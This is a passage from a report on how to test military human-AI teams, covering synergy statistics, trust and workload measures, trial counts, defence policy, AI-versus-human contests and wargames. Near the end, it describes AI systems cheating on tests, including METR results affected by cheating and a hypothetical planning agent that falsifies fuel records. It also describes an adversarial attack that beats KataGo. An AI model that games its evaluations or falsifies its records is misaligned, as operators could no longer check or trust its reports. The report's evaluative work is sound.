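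Random variation can also make a team look worse than it is when its score is compared with max(H, A), the higher of the two solo scores. Suppose the human, the AI and the team would each succeed 85% of the time in the long run, and testers give each of them 200 trials. At least one solo score will usually be above 85% by chance, so max(H, A) will average about 86.4%. On average, the team will therefore appear 1.4 points worse than its better member, although all three are equally good. Testers can avoid this by deciding in advance which solo baseline the team must beat, or by using one set of trials to find the better member and another to measure its score.

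### How often teams beat their better member

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on synergy, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the human and the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. It did better than humans alone by about 0.64 standard deviations.

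The averages combine different results. Adding the AI tended to help where people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to hurt where the AI was better. Combinations also showed performance losses on tasks that involved choosing among options, and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images.

Testers can't use these results to estimate how often a military team would show synergy, because an average effect isn't a success rate. Most of the experiments also asked people to make a single decision with advice from an AI, and they date from 2020 to 2023. A trained crew that has worked with one system for months may know much better when to overrule it. Still, the pattern is a concern for the armed forces. If people tend to lower the performance of an AI that is better than they are, synergy should become rarer as AI improves, unless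 designers find better ways to divide the work.

The National Academies committee noted that a human-AI team can do objectively worse than people working without AI, citing research from as early as 1994. This is a good reason to keep the lower bar of human-alone performance in a test, even when everyone expects the AI to help.

### Measuring the mission and the operator

A human-AI team is tested first on its mission result. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems separates measures of performance, which describe how well a component works, from measures of effectiveness, which describe what the whole system achieves in a mission. The Fury's accuracy at recognising a radar is a measure of performance, and the share of searches that pilot and aircraft complete is a measure of effectiveness. The Department suggests measuring the team's accuracy and response time, and how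 closely the result matches the commander's intent. Researchers also often measure how long an operator who has been watching the automation takes to regain control when it fails.

Testers can't tell from mission results alone why a team succeeded. A pilot may complete every search but be so busy that one more task would cause a failure, so testers also measure workload. A common questionnaire is NASA's Task Load Index, in which operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Testers can also add a second task, such as answering radio calls. A pilot who is running out of spare capacity starts to miss calls before the search itself goes wrong. The Department recommends measuring workload when things go wrong as well as on normal missions, as far as safety permits.

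A well-established way to measure situation awareness is to freeze a simulation without warning, blank the displays and ask questions. The questions follow the three parts of the definition, such as where the Fury is now, why it turned and where it will be in a minute. Testers then score the answers against the simulator's record. They can't freeze a real aircraft, so in flight they ask questions while the pilot works, which adds to the workload they are trying to measure. The Department of Defense tells testers not to rely on operators' own ratings of their awareness, but also not to promise better measures in a test plan unless there will be funding for them.

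Testers can also measure the operator's mental model, which is his or her understanding of how the AI behaves. They can show a pilot 20 situations, ask what the Fury will do in each, and run the software to see whether the pilot was right. Other methods are to ask pilots to think aloud or to explain the system in an interview. The prediction task is probably the most useful for the Fury, because the pilot bases the next directive on a guess about what the aircraft will do.

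Reliance needs a record of when the AI was right. With that record, testers can calculate how much more often operators accept right advice than wrong advice:

Discrimination = share of right advice accepted − share of wrong advice accepted

Testers can score an operator's reliance on the AI by subtracting the percentage of wrong advice the operator accepts from the percentage of right advice they accept. An operator who accepts 95% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice scores 65 points, while one who accepts 90% of both scores zero, because their acceptance doesn't depend on whether the AI is right. Testers should calculate this score separately for each condition, because the average over all missions might look fine even if the operator doesn't adjust to the weather. For example, the AI may be right 95% of the time in clear weather and 70% of the time in heavy rain, while the operator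 checks it equally often in both.

Other measures concern how the members communicate. The National Academies committee reported that researchers increasingly use communication records, because collecting them doesn't interrupt anyone, and mostly analyse who communicates with whom and when, rather than what the messages contain. In a study by Nathan McNeese and colleagues (2018), an AI passed on information less proactively than human teammates did. Over time, the people on its team also became less proactive, and coordination suffered. A test limited to the first few missions might have missed this decline.

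### Where questionnaires and behaviour disagree

Testers measure trust mostly with questionnaires, because it is an attitude. Researchers have produced many trust scales, which differ in their questions and length. The National Academies committee found that it was still unsettled whether these scales are reliable (give consistent results) and valid (measure what they are supposed to measure). Two test teams could therefore both report "high trust" and mean different things.

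A questionnaire that accurately measures a pilot's trust in an AI may still not predict how much the pilot relies on it. A pilot who distrusts the Fury may accept every proposal it makes because there is no time to check them, and one who trusts it may check every proposal because the squadron's rules require it.

Questionnaires about explanations have a similar weakness. The committee describes one that measures "explanation satisfaction", or how well people feel they understand the AI. Someone can be very satisfied with an explanation and still fail to predict the AI's next action. If satisfaction scores and prediction results conflict, testers should give more weight to the prediction results, because a false sense of understanding can lead a pilot to accept a bad manoeuvre.

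The Department of Defense states that testing a human-autonomy team takes more than questionnaires about users' opinions. A pass mark should be based on what operators did, but questionnaires are still worth using because they can explain behaviour that the logs only record. If pilots cancel many searches that were sound, the logs will show the cancellations, and the pilots can tell testers that the route display froze.

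### How many trials and how many crews

Suppose the old team succeeds in 80% of missions and the new team in 90%. Testers want to run enough trials to detect this improvement. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when none exists, and they want an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real. The number of independent trials they need for each version is approximately:

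n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. Testers need about 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) ÷ 0.01 = 196 trials with each version, or 392 in all. To detect an improvement from 80% to 85%, they would need about 900 with each.

The formula assumes that every trial is independent, but trials from the same crew resemble each other. A good crew tends to succeed again and again, so its twentieth mission adds less information than the first mission of a new crew. Statisticians describe this resemblance with the within-crew correlation, ρ (rho), which is 0 if trials from one crew are no more alike than trials from different crews, and 1 if a crew always gets the same result. The number of independent trials that would carry the same information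 is:

Effective trials = total trials ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of trials per crew. Suppose 10 crews fly 20 missions each and ρ is 0.2. The divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8, so 200 missions carry the information of about 42. If the testers observe an 80% success rate, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 92%. With 42 effective trials for each version, their chance of detecting a real improvement from 80% to 90% is only about one in four.

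Flying more missions with the same crews helps little, because at this correlation 10 crews can never provide more information than 50 independent trials (10 ÷ 0.2), however often they fly. The table shows what testers would need to match 196 independent trials for each version.

| Missions per crew | Crews needed | Total missions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 196 |
| 5 | about 71 | about 353 |
| 20 | about 47 | about 941 |

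A better design has every crew fly with both versions, half starting with the old one and half with the new one. A strong crew then raises both scores, so its strength mostly cancels out when testers compare them. If crews differ only in general skill, 20 missions with each version from the same 10 crews would be enough. But crews may also differ in how well they work with the new AI. One crew may learn how the AI behaves in a day while another never does. These differences don't cancel out, and they are the main reason for testing the team. Testers therefore still need a reasonable number of crews, and those crews have to resemble the ones who will use the system.

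Calibrated reliance is even harder to measure, because the better the AI is, the fewer errors its operator has to catch. An AI that is right 95% of the time makes only about 10 errors in 200 trials. If the operator catches six of them, the measured catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. An AI that is right 99% of the time makes about two errors in 200 trials, so testers learn almost nothing about oversight. Testers can plant extra errors, but operators may start to watch for them, as they may with staged handovers.

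A record with no incidents can mislead if it covers few missions. If a team has no friendly-fire incidents in 60 independent missions, its true rate could still be as high as about 5%, because the approximate upper limit is 3 divided by the number of missions. Testers would need about 3,000 missions without an incident to show that the rate is below one in a thousand.

### What the US guidebooks ask for

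The Department of Defense has written two guidebooks that cover these matters. The first, from February 2025, is about AI-enabled systems in general. It excludes systems whose AI consists only of human-written rules, which the Department treats as ordinary software. The guidebook draws on a framework from the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The framework lists 13 things to examine about people and AI, grouped by the stages of the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, a decision-making model devised by US Air Force officer John Boyd.

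| Stage | Topic | What testers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Observe and orient | Mental models | Check how well operators can predict the system |
| | Boundary awareness | Check that they know its limits |
| | Situation awareness | Use more than operators' own ratings |
| | Objectivity of information | Compare its accuracy and uncertainty with what operators need |
| | Utility of information | Test whether it helps them complete their tasks |
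| | Interpretability | Test whether they understand it during sudden peaks in workload |
| | Explanations | Measure their effect on decisions and on the mission |
| Decide | Trust and reliance | Compare trust with the system's performance in each condition |
| | Emergence | Pay for free-play tests and follow up any unexpected behaviour |
| | Workload | Measure it in normal and abnormal conditions |
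| Act | Function allocation | Require a statement of which tasks go to people and which to the AI |
| | Usability | Examine parts in developmental tests and the whole in operational tests |
| | Training quality | Use typical operators |

On training, the Department of Defense rules out engineers, contractors and hand-picked "golden" crews. Free-play tests let operators and opposing forces choose their own actions instead of following a script, which can bring out behaviour that nobody planned for. The framework suggests ways to measure most of the 13 topics but lists no ready-made measures for explanations or emergence.

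The guidebook's section on human-machine teaming gives the example of a person and an AI-managed sensor watching a large area. They might share the whole area or split it, and the split might stay fixed or change during the mission. If it changes, someone or something has to decide when. The Department asks testers to measure how these transfers of work affect the team, as well as whether the mission succeeds. It also treats attention as a resource that the team must direct to the most important tasks, and wants instruments to record where it goes. The Department acknowledges that researchers have barely studied how individual teammates' resources affect the team's results.

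The Department left a fuller discussion of reinforcement learning, the method behind much game-playing AI, to later editions of the guidebook. Testers of a dogfighting program can use most of the table above, but they will find less about how an AI that learned by trial and error might exploit a flaw in its simulator, or how to check whether it has.

The second guidebook, from September 2025, covers autonomous systems that act physically, such as the Fury. It excludes decision aids that only advise people, so testers of Project Maven would turn to the first. Its main advice on human-autonomy teaming is to fit the test to the operator's role:

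- If a person must approve each action, testers should concentrate on the interface and on whether it enables an informed decision.
- If a person monitors the system and can step in, they should test whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the person, and whether the person responds well.
- If the system runs without a person, they should test whether it stays reliable and within the commander's intent.

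The Department of Defense also asks testers to measure situation awareness and communication for both the human and the AI. Tests should check whether the Fury correctly identifies what its pilot is trying to do and whether the pilot understands what the Fury is doing. They should cover stressed and tired operators as well as rested ones, because a display that a rested operator can read may be unreadable to the same person at the end of a long mission.

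The Department acknowledges weaknesses in these methods. Current tests rely on single-use cases that don't show how people and machines perform as partners. The methods also rest on the assumption that human responses are predictable and carry over from one setting to another, which may be false under stress. Validating the measures of trust and awareness will take a lot of money and specialist staff. Neither guidebook is binding or sets a score that a team must reach.

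### Directive 3000.09 and British policy

Directive 3000.09 is binding, but it applies only to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force (quoted in Singh and Szajnfarber, *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*). It also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand.

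The Department of Defense's September guidebook reproduces the Directive's main testing rules. Weapons must undergo rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic developmental and operational tests, including a search for unexpected behaviour. Testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the autonomy software on new data. After the first operational test, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can require further testing if a change creates a new operating state, such as a new search mode. Larger changes may require a new operational test of the whole weapon. Systems subject to the Directive's review process also need senior officials' approval before formal development and again before fielding.

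These testing rules focus on the weapon. The service that owns it must watch for changes in its design or operational environment that call for more testing. But operators may gradually stop checking the weapon's target proposals, just as the Fury's pilot stopped checking routes. This would weaken the human judgment that the Directive is meant to protect, yet on a plain reading it would not count as a change in design or environment, so it would not trigger more testing. A service could detect the decline by repeating the reliance measures at fixed intervals.

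In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the British Ministry of Defence set out five principles for all military AI, not only weapons: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The principle of understanding is the closest to team testing. It requires the relevant people to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and designers to build in the means for them to do so. In November 2024 the ministry followed with Joint Service Publication 936, a directive on how defence organisations should make their AI dependable.

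The British approach therefore covers an intelligence analyst's decision aid that Directive 3000.09 would leave out. But "appropriately understand" is no easier to test than "appropriate levels of human judgment". In both countries, someone has to turn the phrase into a measure, such as the share of the AI's actions that operators predict correctly. CNAS made the same criticism of the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and recommended that policy offices work with engineers to turn them into quantities testers can assess.

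### Testing different ways to divide the work

Many testers take the division of work between operator and AI as given. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, argue that testers should compare different divisions, which they call architectures. An architecture specifies who does which task and how each side can affect the other's decisions.

Singh and Szajnfarber built a simulation in which an uncrewed ground vehicle crosses a network of roads that may be mined. A drone scans the road ahead, a person or an AI classifies the road as clear or not clear, and a person or an AI then chooses the route. The AI works faster than the person, but its accuracy varies a lot with the terrain, while the person is more consistent. If the vehicle meets a mine, it waits while the mine is removed. They recorded the travel time and the number of mines hit for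 each human-AI architecture and for human-only and AI-only baselines.

In one architecture, the person and the AI each classify the types of terrain that suit them best. In another, the AI classifies roads but needs human approval. In a third, the person classifies the roads, and the AI may overrule a decision if its confidence is at least 10 percentage points higher. Other versions let the person veto a route, choose from several routes, or tell the AI to be cautious or aggressive.

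The architecture made a statistically significant difference even when the abilities of the person and the AI stayed the same. The environment and its interaction with the architecture also mattered. Enlarging the map without changing the density of mines greatly changed how some architectures compared with others. Some of the teams' results fell outside the range between the human-only and AI-only baselines, so a tester could not have used those baselines alone to set limits on how a team would perform.

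The main weakness is that the simulated person follows rules written by the researchers. In the approval architecture, the person becomes more willing to accept the AI's classifications after each correct one, and raises the required confidence by 20% after the vehicle hits a mine. In another architecture, a string of clear roads makes the person increasingly nervous. These rules are plausible, but real soldiers might react more strongly, more weakly or not at all. As Helmer pointed out, no one has yet validated a simulated operator.

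Singh accepts this limit in a thesis on the same testbed, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, which presents such simulations as a way to help designers decide which architectures to test with people. The thesis also reports that some architectures were sensitive to changes in trust between the human and the AI. Testers could deliberately vary trust in trials of those architectures, for example by having the AI make several early errors with some crews, and spend less on testing the rest. Simulation can narrow the candidate designs, for example from ten to two, but it can't measure real catch rates or settle which design to use.

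### Whether test organisations can do the work

Testing teams properly takes people, aircraft and time on a range. The later National Academies committee, in its study for the US Air Force, found that the service had no repeatable process for developing measures of how people and AI systems perform together. Without such a process, each programme has to invent its own measures, and commanders can't easily compare one team with another or with last year's version.

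The Air Force's 412th Test Wing, which plans and conducts the service's flight tests, has about 90 aircraft and flies more than 1,900 test missions a year, according to the National Academies. In the earlier sample-size example, two software versions would each be tested by a separate group of 47 crews. If each crew flew 20 missions, the test would take about 1,880 missions, nearly the wing's annual total, to compare the versions in one set of conditions. Using simulators, the same crews for both versions and several trials per flight would greatly reduce that number, but live tests will never provide hundreds of independent trials for every update.

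The National Academies committee wanted tests with users before each software update, especially if the update changes what operators see or how the system behaves. It judged the Department's usual sequence of developmental and then operational tests reasonable for software that always responds the same way, but unsustainable for systems with embedded AI. It also called for better testbeds and a dedicated AI maintenance workforce to watch for declining accuracy, decide when to retrain models and coordinate with testers. Testers might be able to keep up by running a short standard test with a few crews for every update, and a full test only when the short one shows a change in behaviour.

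CNAS recommended that the Department of Defense give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, so that programmes don't each build their own. It also recommended that operators work with developers early, when changes are cheapest, and that contracts require developers to disclose which parts of a system use AI. However, the Department acknowledges that current modelling and simulation is not yet ready for testing AI under realistic mission conditions, and that tools approved for conventional systems will probably need to be validated again. It also notes that many programmes lack the time, money or staff to test AI across the wide range of conditions it may meet.

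The Pentagon has reduced its central oversight of operational testing. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. The order did not directly cut the ranges or aircrews of the individual services, which conduct most operational tests, but it left fewer people to review the services' test plans and question their results. For human-AI teams, such a review would include checking whether the crews were typical, whether there were enough of them, and whether anyone measured what they did when the AI was wrong.

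## Contests and wargames between AI and people

A contest between an AI and a person takes far fewer people, aircraft and range hours than a test of the two working as a team. The organisers need a game, a program and a willing opponent, and they get a score that anyone can understand. But commanders mostly want to know how well the AI would work with people, which the score doesn't measure.

### AlphaStar in StarCraft II

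In *StarCraft II*, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time on a map that neither can see in full. In October 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that its program AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the game's top league.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe how they trained it. AlphaStar began by imitating people, using 971,000 recorded games, and this alone put it above 84% of human players. It then spent 44 days in a "league", a form of self-play with a growing pool of opponents. Simple self-play can go round in circles, like a rock-paper-scissors player who switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. To avoid this, the league included "exploiters", programs whose job was to find flaws in the main ones. For half of a main program's games, the training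 procedure also favoured opponents that it struggled to beat:

Chance of choosing an opponent ∝ (1 − x)ᵖ

Here x is the share of games that the program wins against that opponent, and p sets how strongly the procedure favours difficult opponents. If p is 2 and the program beats three opponents 95%, 70% and 40% of the time, it would play about 80% of these games against the opponent it beats 40% of the time, and fewer than 1% against the one it beats 95% of the time.

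A computer can act faster than any person and look everywhere at once, so DeepMind consulted professional players and restricted AlphaStar:

- Speed: it could take at most 22 different actions in five seconds, or 264 a minute.
- View: it saw full detail only within a movable camera view, and moving the camera used up an action.
- Reaction time: it took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it saw. It also decided in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could react late to a surprise.

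AlphaStar kept some advantages, such as being able to select units anywhere on the map, but a professional player approved the conditions. Raising the limit on how fast it could act made AlphaStar weaker, possibly because it spent its training on fine control of units instead of learning varied strategies.

The final version played anonymously on the game's public server, playing 30 games as each of the three "races" a player can choose. Its ratings put it above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

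Most of these opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar and had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure whether people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. In DeepMind's announcement of the result, *AlphaStar* (2019), the professional player Grzegorz Komincz said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. A military enemy would have much more reason to look for weaknesses, and perhaps years to find them.

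### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The best-known contest between AI and a military operator took place in August 2020. DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, had invited eight teams to build programs that could fly a simulated F-16 in a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the three-day final, which they helped run at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The programs fought the laboratory's own agents on the first day and each other on the second. On the third day, the top four competed in a knockout, and the winner faced an F-16 pilot.

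The winner came from Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), it beat an experienced Air Force pilot, call sign "Banger", five fights to none. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, reported that Banger had watched the earlier rounds and tried evasive manoeuvres, but never got to fire a shot.

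No aircraft fired real or simulated bullets. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, give the rules. An aircraft damaged its opponent by keeping it within a narrow cone in front of its nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet:

Damage per second = (3,000 − d) ÷ 2,500

where d is the distance in feet. The rate is 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. A fight ended when either aircraft had no "health" left or after 300 seconds. An aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet also lost.

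These rules suited a computer. The simulator gave each program its opponent's position, speed, orientation and remaining health without sensor noise, and accepted new control inputs 50 times a second. Banger flew with a joystick and a virtual-reality headset. Pilots helped the organisers design his display to give him similar information, but he had to read it and decide what to do. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), which entered its own program, noted that fighter pilots don't typically train in virtual reality, and that Heron's program won by facing its opponents and shooting, a difficult manoeuvre that pilots rarely use.

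Five fights against one pilot are a small sample. If they were independent, the program's true win rate against Banger could plausibly be as low as about 48%. But the fights were very one-sided, and Lockheed Martin's program, which finished second in the tournament, also won 5–0 in separate matches against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course. So the best programs were probably better than good pilots at this game.

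It is unclear how much this matters for real air combat. Christopher Bassler of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, argues in CSBA's *The Future of Air Warfare* that one-on-one gun fights are increasingly outdated because modern aircraft can detect and shoot at each other from much further away. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the trials for DARPA, said the AI beat the pilot "in this limited environment", and told Fortune (2020), "We pilots never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone."

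Javorsek hoped that an AI would eventually handle the dogfight while the pilot on board directed several aircraft. The 2020 contest tested only the AI's part of this arrangement, since Banger gave the AI no orders and never had to decide whether to let it fight. DARPA's wider programme, Air Combat Evolution, later flew AI in a real aircraft, the X-62A.

### From commercial games to military wargames

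A wargame may favour one side from the start. In May 2020 DARPA began a programme called Gamebreaker to measure this imbalance with AI. DARPA calls a game balanced if players of equal skill each win about half the time. According to DARPA's *Gamebreaker AI Effort Gets Under Way* (2020), nine teams would look for the features, tactics and rule changes that upset the balance most. Defense Daily reported that each team received $1 million for 18 months.

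When testers interpret a score, they should account for any advantage the scenario gives one side. Suppose the Blue side wins 70% of games between equally skilled players. An AI that wins 70% of its games as Blue has shown only that it is about as good as its opponents. If it also wins 45% as Red, where an equal player would win 30%, it is probably better than they are. Testers should therefore have the AI and its opponents swap sides, or at least find out how much the scenario favors one side.

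DARPA's Javorsek hoped to go further by using the methods to create imbalance in the Department of Defense's own wargames, Breaking Defense (2020) reported. Most of the entries it described used commercial games such as *StarCraft*, but Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor, chose *Command: Modern Operations*, a detailed simulation of Cold War and present-day conflicts. The Air Force Research Laboratory then asked teams to build AI players for the same game. A programme manager quoted by NSIN (2021), the Pentagon innovation office that managed the competition, said recent AI had "shattered expectations" about how well machines could plan large operations. This is an organiser's assessment of its own event, and confirming it would require a comparison with trained military planners.

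Hung, Hare and colleagues (2022) at the US Army Research Laboratory, in *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)*, called existing AI "woefully inadequate" for complex military decisions. Successful game-playing programs had usually learned in settings with fixed rules, where the value of each outcome was easy to calculate. In a wargame, opponents deceive each other, allies may or may not cooperate, and the rules can change. It can also be hard to tell which of a hundred earlier decisions led to a win and should be rewarded. Hung and colleagues built a simplified wargame, ARL Battlespace, in which people and AI agents can play on either side. They left out details such as local terrain so that AI could practise cooperation and deception more often.

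Research funded by Britain's Ministry of Defence has used *StarCraft II* to study AI that helps commanders instead of playing for them. *Human augmentation by AI agents in C2*, by Sanchez, describes AI that estimates where unseen enemy units are and whether the opponent has changed strategy. (C2, or command and control, means deciding what forces should do and directing them.) The AI located some types of unit better than others, and knowing which could be useful, since a commander could send reconnaissance to look for the rest.

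The developers then showed company employees segments of a game using three versions of the display, with no explanations, text explanations or graphical explanations. By the fourth segment, the average reliability rating for the display without explanations had fallen to 2.1 out of 5, while the graphical version stayed above 3 throughout. Participants also trusted both explained versions more. But the participants weren't soldiers, and the study collected their opinions and didn't show that anyone made better decisions.

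### General models on unfamiliar games

AlphaStar trained for 44 days on one game, and that training would not have enabled it to fly an F-16. By 2026, general-purpose models could learn some unfamiliar games as they played. The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs AI tests. People can solve all of the games, which come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things.

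In the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5, made by Anthropic, scored 30.2% in July. In September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026):

| Harness | Score | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.7% | Comparing models from different companies |
| Provider Adapter | 99.9% | Showing what the model can do with features designed by its developer |

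A harness is the software around a model that shows it the game, manages its memory and passes on its moves. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, which is the information available to it at any moment. Both scores date from the same day, so the gap shows how much the result depended on the harness, not that the model improved.

For military testers, the harness is part of the system being tested. If a contractor reports the 99.9% score and then installs the model in a planning system with a different memory, the score no longer applies to the system officers will use. ARC-AGI-3 also has no enemy who studies the model and no partner whose intentions the model has to guess. Rapid progress on the benchmark weakens one of the Army researchers' objections, that AI couldn't cope with unfamiliar rules, but it has little bearing on whether AI can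 handle deception or cooperation.

### Language models and experts in the same wargame

AI that proposes courses of action is more useful to planners than AI that wins games. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Saying "AI"* that military decision-support systems can generate, evaluate and rank alternative plans for a commander. They also warn that criticisms of one type of military AI don't always apply to another. Similarly, one program's success in dogfights is little evidence that a different program will rank plans sensibly.

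A crisis plan can't be scored the way a dogfight can, so researchers have compared AI's choices with those of experts. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China with 214 national-security experts, who played in teams. The researchers then had language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, simulate teams facing the same situation.

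The models and the experts broadly agreed on the general response but often differed on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Choices also varied between models and depended on whether the researchers asked for a decision directly or first had the model write out a discussion among the players. Those discussions were unnaturally harmonious. Describing all the players as pacifists in some runs and as aggressive sociopaths in others did not significantly change the results.

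The models are now several generations old, so newer ones may choose differently. The experts' choices weren't necessarily right, since nobody knows how the crisis would have ended. The experiment does show that agreement on the general response can hide differences over specific actions, and in a crisis those actions may start a war. It also gives testers a reason to be wary of using language models as simulated operators. A test of calibrated reliance needs both cautious and bold simulated officers, but the ones these models produced were much alike.

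The experiment also did not put experts and models on the same team. An expert might have rejected a model's aggressive proposal, or might have become more aggressive after reading it. In *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) call for planning systems that officers can correct as they go. Soldiers have tried one planning assistant, COA-GPT, in simulated missions. One open research problem Madison and colleagues list is how people's roles should change as the AI on their team becomes more capable.

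### Strong average play can hide weaknesses

An AI can beat nearly everyone and still lose badly to an opponent who knows its weakness. Suppose one program wins 95%, 95% and 20% of its games against three enemy tactics, while another wins 68% against each. If the tactics are equally common, the first program has the higher average, 70% against 68%. But an enemy who knows the first program's weakness would always use the third tactic and win 80% of the time, while none of the three tactics would win more than 32% of games against the second program.

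Ratings can hide the same problem. To calculate AlphaStar's rating, Vinyals and colleagues used this formula, which comes from the game's publisher:

Chance of winning = Φ[(r − s) ÷ 568]

Here r is the player's rating, s is the opponent's, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. A player rated 440 points higher should win about 78% of the time. Because each player has a single rating, the formula always predicts that A will beat C if A is rated above B and B above C. It therefore can't represent three players who each beat one of the others, as in rock, paper, scissors.

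*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to attack KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any person. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the attacker. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. The method also worked against other leading Go programs, and a human expert could learn to use it without a computer's help.

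KataGo had played millions of games against itself without learning to defend against the ring attack, probably because a sensible player has little reason to try it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training KataGo on positions from the attack, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the design of its neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none survived a new attacker trained to beat it. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring attack.

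Go has fixed rules and no hidden information, so such a weakness should be easier to fix there than in most settings. A military AI may not have one that is as easy to exploit. An enemy may be unable to play thousands of practice games against a copy of the system, for example, or may find that the tactic requires a turn its aircraft can't make. Testers should still look for weaknesses directly instead of relying on a high win rate. They could freeze the software and train exploiters against it, much as DeepMind did during training, then see whether trained pilots can reproduce any tactic that works.

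A human partner might help, because people can understand the Go attack, and someone watching KataGo could notice the threatened ring and intervene. But that person would have to overrule a program that is usually right, in a position where it is confident and most people would defer to it. Testers could include known attacks in team trials to measure how often operators overrule the program when it is wrong.

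### When an AI exploits the score or the simulator

Besides having weaknesses that an opponent can exploit, an AI can exploit weaknesses in the test. DeMay and colleagues encountered this risk when they trained their own dogfighting agents. A reward given only at the end of a fight gives an untrained agent very little to learn from, so developers often add smaller rewards along the way, for example for getting behind the opponent. This technique is called reward shaping. DeMay and colleagues warn that these rewards can encourage behaviour the developers never intended. They preferred to start their agents on easier tasks and gradually increase the difficulty.

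Heron's head-on attacks show how difficult it can be to separate skill from exploitation of the simulator. The simulator's reward counted damage to the opponent, and flying straight at another aircraft is a quick way to cause damage. It also risks a collision, which is far more serious for a pilot than for a program that can be restarted. The tactic was legal and took great precision. Whether it would be good flying outside the simulator depends on how accurately real sensors locate the other aircraft and how much risk of losing its own aircraft the Air Force will accept.

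General-purpose models have made the problem harder because they may look for ways around a task as well as ways to do it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied with how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated, and METR did not consider the figures robust.

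A hypothetical example shows why the counting matters. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of planning tasks. It succeeds honestly in 60, passes by cheating in 15, and fails in 25.

| How testers count the 15 cheating attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As successes | 75% |
| As failures | 60% |
| Left out of the total | 71% |

None of these figures is right for every purpose. Counting the 15 cheating attempts as failures shows how often the model did the task as intended, but it might have succeeded at some of them if it couldn't cheat. Leaving them out assumes that it would have done about as well on them as on the rest. The attempts also matter in themselves for a fielded system, because a planning agent that changes its own fuel records to make a route feasible gives its operator false information that the operator may be unable to check. Testers should therefore report cheating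 separately and repeat important trials in a second simulator that doesn't share the first one's flaws.

### What a win over a person says about working beside one

A fair win over a skilled person shows that an AI can perform part of a task to a high standard under the conditions of the contest. This matters because commanders have little reason to give a pilot an AI partner that cannot fly. A win may also get the AI some attention from people who would otherwise dismiss it. Javorsek said AlphaDogfight was meant to earn the respect of fighter pilots.

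An AI's win over a person is weak evidence about synergy, because the two never worked as a team. At most, it suggests that the AI is the better of the two, which raises the score a team would have to beat. Even that isn't certain, because an AI that beats a pilot in a duel may not do better on a mission. Heron's program beat Banger 5–0, but each might have shot down 90% of less skilled opponents, or Banger might have been better at avoiding an airliner.

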